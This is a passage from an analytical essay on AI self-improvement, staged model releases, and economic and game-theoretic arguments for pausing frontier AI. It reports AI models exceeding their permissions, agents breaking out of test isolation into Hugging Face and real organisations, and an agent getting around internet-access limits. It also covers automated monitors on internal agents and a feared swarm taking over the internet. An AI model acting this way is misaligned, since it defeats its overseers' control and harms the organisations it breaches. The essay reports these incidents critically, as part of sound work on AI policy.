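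Such a head start lasts only until another developer catches up or a similar model leaks. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The two companies judge cyber abilities differently, so that gap is only a rough guide, but defenders should probably plan on having months rather than years. That is little time for organisations that install security updates once or twice a year.

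On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unfinished, would reach the Critical level, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, Reuters reported. It confirmed the Critical classification on 1 September. Two days later it began giving Astra to selected organisations, and paying ChatGPT users were due to get access over the following days. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and only a small group of testers has the full cyber functions, according to Axios and OpenAI's launch materials.

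Most customers therefore got most of the model after a delay of about a month. Security professionals outside the test group did not get the functions most useful to them, although OpenAI plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak. The arrangement also depends on the public version continuing to refuse when people try to trick it. Withholding the whole model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, protects better against such tricks, but it also keeps the model's harmless abilities from everybody else.

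The next version of Astra had a different fault. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

OpenAI had to change the model or confine it better, so withholding it from the public made sense. Screening users' requests would not have solved the problem, because a filter can block a request for a cyberattack but does much less against a model that exceeds its permissions while doing a harmless task. Limiting access to trusted customers would not have helped much either, since the model could still exceed its permissions while working for them.

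Customers lost whatever improvements 6.1 would have brought, but they did not wait long for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. Frequent releases make it easier to cancel one, since the next is only weeks away. A developer that released one model a year would face far more pressure to ship a doubtful one.

### Risk before release

Postponing a model's public release does not prevent harm during testing, because the developer runs the model long before the public can. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test that was supposed to keep them isolated. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that were set up incorrectly, the earliest in April, Anadolu Agency reported.

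Axios reported that in August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Testing for dangerous abilities carries its own risk, because evaluators have to give a model the tools and freedom to use them. A more realistic test can do more harm if its isolation fails.

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. Anthropic halted external cyber tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. After another incident in September, in which an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI paused further training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Anthropic's pause in late November was broader than its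 summer one, covering general releases and the early training of the next model.

These delays set abilities back less than the speed of progress might suggest. If abilities double every four months, a complete two-week stop leaves them about 8% lower than they would have been, and a two-month stop leaves them about 30% lower. The true losses would be smaller, because researchers can work on other things during a pause. A pause also gives a developer weeks to test models that are not changing.

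Safeguards can also fail through neglect. The August report disclosed that Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An ability that doubles every four months grows almost sevenfold in eleven months, so a gap that was harmless with the models in use at first may be dangerous by the time someone notices it.

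### The gap between internal and public models

Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release. Staff already used it heavily for coding, agent tasks and producing data. The model was one of the three unreleased models in METR's study, all better than any the public had seen, according to Rodriguez.

If abilities double every four months, internal models with a six-month lead are 2.8 times as capable as public ones. A developer widens this gap when it withholds a model from customers but lets its own staff use it. The public then faces a larger jump in abilities at the next release, which OpenAI sought to avoid when it argued for gradual release.

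Internal use can also be riskier than public use. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems used widely inside AI companies may have an opportunity to influence how their successors are trained and the evidence about their safety. Customers have no such opportunity. A fault in an internal model could therefore carry over into later models, and a test of the finished product might miss it.

In August about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The company analysed more than a billion decisions from that month, of which an automated monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. A separate system flags one or two transcripts per thousand for review, and about 50 urgent cases a week reach people. Human reviewers see only what the automated systems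 select, so these counts do not measure how many serious cases the systems missed.

Business Today also reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one July week went to safety work. Anthropic considers the figure conservative, and some safety research depends more on people than on computing power. The share matters less than the time it takes to build safeguards. If AI speeds up work on new abilities but not work on safeguards, S stays the same while D gets shorter, so the alarm level has to fall.

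Outsiders could follow the gap more closely if developers published each internal model's benchmark scores and the date when most employees could start using it. METR used such dates to place Anthropic's unreleased models on the same timeline as the public ones, and Brinsa considers them among the most useful information in METR's assessment. Publishing scores and dates would let outsiders prepare for a model before its release. It would also reveal much less about Anthropic's methods than publishing the redacted details would. McCandlish defended those redactions in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces.

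## Whether the pace ought to be kept up

Altman and Amodei draw opposite conclusions from exponential progress. Altman saw no reason to stop multiplying investment, but in September 2026 Amodei called the growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026).

### What a delay costs

In the September essay where he called for a slowdown, Amodei also stressed the case for speed. He wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly accelerate economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

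About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI eventually prevented a tenth of these deaths, each year of delay would mean about six million more deaths. The loss of income could also be large. If AI raised economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, a one-year delay would leave incomes about 7% lower at every later date while the fast growth lasted.

However, a delay in training a model does not delay cures by the same amount. In his June essay on policy, Amodei noted that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European approval, and he expected the number of AI-designed drugs to overwhelm the process. Cutting approval to five years would bring each drug to patients two or three years sooner, while delaying a model by six weeks would delay it by six weeks at most.

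The six million lives, about 0.07% of the world's population, also have to be weighed against the danger. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 0.07 percentage points. If AI could prevent every death, the threshold would be about 0.7 points. The humanitarian case for speed is therefore strong only if the danger is tiny or if extra time would do almost nothing to reduce it.

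### Rivals and idle chips

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown because of rivalry, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei shares the worry, and wrote in June that a country three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He concluded that democracies should share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his September plan for slowing kept this condition and added stronger protection against model theft.

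How much a leading country can slow down depends on how quickly its rival would catch up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances through its own research and through diffusion, which here means picking up the leader's methods. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy. Let u be the ratio of diffusion to own research in the follower's progress at the moment of the halt. For a follower that had been keeping pace,

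time to catch up = lead · (1 + u) · ln(1 + u) / u

If four fifths of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, u is 4 and a six-month lead lasts 12 months. If the follower copies nothing, the lead lasts six months. Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project and worked out what share of diffusion would produce it, rather than measuring that share. The mechanism is plausible, but a government can't use it to determine how many months it has.

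Another argument against a pause is that computing power would accumulate while developers held back, so progress would be much faster when it resumed. Gan's model also gives an estimate of this effect. It covers the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and assumes this takes 18 months at full speed. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the pace of research. After a 12-month pause, research would run twice as fast, and the same progress would take about 11 months. The pause would therefore delay AI that surpasses human scientists in every field by only about five months.

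But safety research would continue during those 12 months. If both countries pause for a year, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's example falls from 80% to 27%, even with the faster progress afterwards. This result assumes that the first country to finish makes the other's AI harmless. Without that assumption, the chance is still 79% even with a two-year pause. Companies may also accumulate fewer chips than the model implies, because it assumes that they keep buying chips at the same rate when they can't use them to train better models.

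### What slowing is meant to achieve

Amodei's June essay compared Congress to a tree that takes a full day to say hello. If time horizons double every four months, they grow 512-fold in the three years that a law may take to pass. Early rules are also a problem because, as Amodei noted, people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is hard to control, and rigid safety requirements can take up most of a company's effort while missing the largest risks. Slowing AI down would let lawmakers wait for better evidence without falling as far behind.

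Oversight inside a company has a similar problem, because self-improvement leaves staff less time to test each model and AI systems will have made more of the changes staff have to check. Amodei's other reason for slowing was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

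Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not deceive people or attack computers to any significant degree, so researchers had little to study. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the danger. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* adds that the time could also be used outside AI companies to improve security around biological laboratories.

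Proposals to slow down differ mainly in who has to act. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked for government support for an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for setting the pace of automated AI development. A person could support developing these tools without wanting to use them yet. The AI Futures Project uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a given level of ability.

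Amodei's September plan had three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

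Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Musk also endorsed the call but thought research was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He suggested companies could withhold new abilities from the public instead. That would not stop AI from speeding up its own development, since developers would still have the new models.

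Others want a full stop. Alex Amadori, who works at the campaign group ControlAI, had already argued in June, in *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide and that controlling its release is not enough. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ban avoids having to choose a safe speed, but someone must still decide which systems count as superintelligent before a developer finishes building one. An American law would also leave other countries free to continue.

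In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His reasons were the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, the benefits of AI, and his belief that companies can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. The danger of authoritarian states building AI first would then disappear. The benefits would justify accepting some risk, but how much depends on their size. The belief that companies can build AI safely matters most, and thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei holds it or how he would notice if he were wrong.

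### Growth against a risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones studied how much risk the benefits could justify in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In a simple version of his model, a society uses AI for T years and then stops for good. While it uses AI, consumption grows at a rate g and humanity faces a constant yearly risk δ of extinction. Expected wellbeing is

W(T) = e^(−δT) · u(c₀ · e^(gT))

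The first factor is the chance that humanity survives all T years. The function u gives a person's wellbeing at a given level of consumption, and c₀ is consumption today. Another year of AI adds g · c · u′(c) to wellbeing through growth and takes away δ · u(c) through the risk. The society should stop when these are equal, or

u(c) / (c · u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra consumption benefits them less. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk each year, the society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

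The date this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. A standard formula is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ) / (1 − θ)

where θ is the curvature and log c replaces the last term if θ is 1. Set today's consumption to 1, and suppose that a year of life is now worth six years of consumption. With θ at 2, this makes ū equal to 7, so wellbeing is 7 − 1/c and the value of a year of life is 7c − 1. It reaches ten when c is 11/7, a rise of 57%, which takes four and a half years at 10% growth.

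AI may also lengthen lives, as Jones allows. A simple way to include this is to multiply W by life expectancy, which grows at a rate λ while the society uses AI. The right side of the stopping rule then becomes g/(δ − λ). In the last two columns of the table, λ is 0.5% a year, which adds about ten weeks each year for someone with 40 years left to live.

| Curvature θ | Stop after | Total extinction risk | Stop after, if AI lengthens lives | Total extinction risk |
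|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 33% | 140 years | 75% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 4% | 11 years | 10% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 2% | 5.7 years | 6% |

If the curvature of the utility function is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, and the society in the model accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich. If the curvature is 2, wellbeing is 6 today and cannot rise above 7, so even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of at most one in seven. Economists use both values, so the model gives no single answer about how long to continue.

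Longer lives change the answer even for people who care little about becoming richer. If life expectancy grew by 1% a year, it would offset the 1% risk, and the society would never choose to stop while the gains lasted. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases can therefore accept much more danger than someone who expects only higher incomes. But if the yearly risk were 2% and AI did not lengthen lives, g/δ would be 5, which is less than a year of life is already worth, so the society should not start, whatever the curvature.

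The model makes stopping look worse than it is in one respect, because it assumes the decision is permanent. A society that stops until it has safer methods loses only the time it spends waiting. That loss falls mostly on people alive now who might die before the cures arrive, so anyone who gives more weight to later generations has more reason to wait.

The formula can also help in choosing a slower pace. Suppose growth and the yearly risk both fall by half. Since g/δ stays the same, the society should still stop at the same level of consumption. It takes twice as long to get there, but the total risk along the way is unchanged. Slowing reduces the total risk only if it cuts the yearly risk by a larger factor than it cuts growth. For example, if growth falls from 10% to 5% but the yearly risk falls from 1% to 0.25%, the total risk of reaching any given income is halved. Amodei is therefore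 right to ask what to do with the extra time, and the same question applies to any slowdown.

### An agreement with a time limit

Both countries in Gan's model would be better off pausing together than racing, but each would do better still by advancing in secret while the other waited. In his example, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country and a race 1.0, while an undetected advance is worth 3.2 to the country that makes it. Gan says these values are illustrative.

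Inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month. If the other country has w months to respond before the cheater overtakes it, the chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A cheater caught in time ends up in a race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

2.5 ≥ 1.0 · (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 · e^(−mw)

which works out as m ≥ 0.383/w. Each country pays 27m for the inspections and gains only 1.5 from the pause, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.056 a month. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 6.9 months.

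At the start of the pause, a country six months behind the leader would need 12 months to catch up in secret. A secret programme that starts later has more chips, because they keep arriving during the pause. The time needed to catch up therefore falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, although neither country's AI has officially improved. It drops below 6.9 months in month 19, and after that the burden of the necessary inspections outweighs the benefit of the pause.

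| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | never starts |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries carry out the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | never starts |

The AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China includes a pause from 2035 to 2040, which at 60 months is far longer than any pause in the table. The obvious remedy is to limit new chips as well as training. The response time shrinks only because compute grows, so a freeze on chips would stop the decline. Gan does not model such a freeze, and it would require more of both countries, since chips are also used to serve customers and run the rest of the economy.

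The precise dates matter less than the direction, since Gan chose the national values and inspection costs without data. He also treats being overtaken for a while as a decisive loss, although in his own example a leader overtaken during a three-year pause still reaches the top level of ability first after it restarts. The inspections only have to make cheating unprofitable, so a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A government that feared extinction or conquest would probably demand better odds.

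Deterrence can also fail if a race is too dangerous. It works only if a country that discovers cheating is willing to resume development, but a country that sees an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race may prefer to keep waiting. At that level of danger in Gan's model, the threat to resume becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only from about month 6 to month 10.

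Governments may not want to be inspected. Gan considers the resources that inspection would take but not the secrets that inspectors could learn. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to protect its own secrets, and governments would have more to hide from a military rival. Trust is also low to begin with. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei's support for chip controls makes that reading understandable, even if he wants the controls to make slowing down safer.

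### Calling for a slowdown while speeding up

The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have continued to release more capable models since September, and METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Alberto notes that some readers took Amodei's first essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's share offering. thezvi makes the more serious charge that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to set an example of safety, and so encourages others to race too.

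Amodei replies that a company in the lead can pull the others towards better practices. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. He admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field" and that a company can set an example without leading, though less powerfully. These admissions weaken his reply, because it then justifies staying near the front but not going faster than everyone else.

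He also points to a sacrifice by Anthropic, which delayed the early training of its next model by at least six weeks, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He calls the delay very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. The delay is small for the world. With abilities doubling every four months, it leaves the company's models at most 21% less capable than they would have been, and customers can buy a competitor's.

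A company that slows down alone cannot delay the best available AI for much longer than the next company takes to catch up, which is a good reason to want rules for everyone. But Gan's account of diffusion applies to companies as well as countries. If rivals learn much of what they know from the leader, they will slow down when it does. The leader can then slow down for longer than its current lead without being overtaken, and it bears more responsibility for the pace of progress.

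Anthropic has taken some of the steps it recommends. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access similar to that of employees since mid-October. thezvi thinks the companies have fallen short of the full promise because they want to protect their intellectual property. Mother Jones adds that the evaluators work at the company's discretion, unlike the bank examiners with whom Anthropic compares them. During the project, Anthropic offered a job to one co-author of METR's study, who declined it. METR now requires people in that position to withdraw.

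The most direct attempt to limit self-improvement is Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days for legislation. If abilities double every four months, a 14-day wait means researchers use models about 8% less capable than the newest. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the newest models would be 1.4 to 1.7 times as capable as those researchers could use. Anthropic's voluntary wait will therefore do little to slow self-improvement, but it gives staff two weeks to test each model before using it to help build the next.

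A longer wait could backfire if only one country adopted it. Gan tested a similar rule in which research has to use older models. The rule lowered the chance that the leader's own AI would cause a catastrophe from 75% to 68%, but when a rival was racing, it raised the overall chance from 80% to 87%. The delay comes late, when the models are most dangerous, and gives a less careful rival time to catch up. A rule that limited research to 5% of compute and gave 25% to safety throughout lowered the overall chance to 41%. These figures come from the same invented scenario, so they don't measure the actual danger, but they suggest that legislation should increase safety research as well as impose a wait.

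Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* earlier proposed that companies set their own speed limits, with an exception if keeping to the limit would put them behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. In a close race, every company may believe that the exception applies to it. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* avoids this problem by having developers pause together when a model fails tests for dangerous abilities. That requires companies to accept each other's test results, or a government to enforce the pauses.

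Amodei's November principles would give the government that role. Companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, submit to independent tests, and meet safety thresholds before advancing. The government could block models it found unsafe. He wants to let states pass stricter laws in most areas and to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obey the new rules. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the chances of such a law, but Trump can still veto it.
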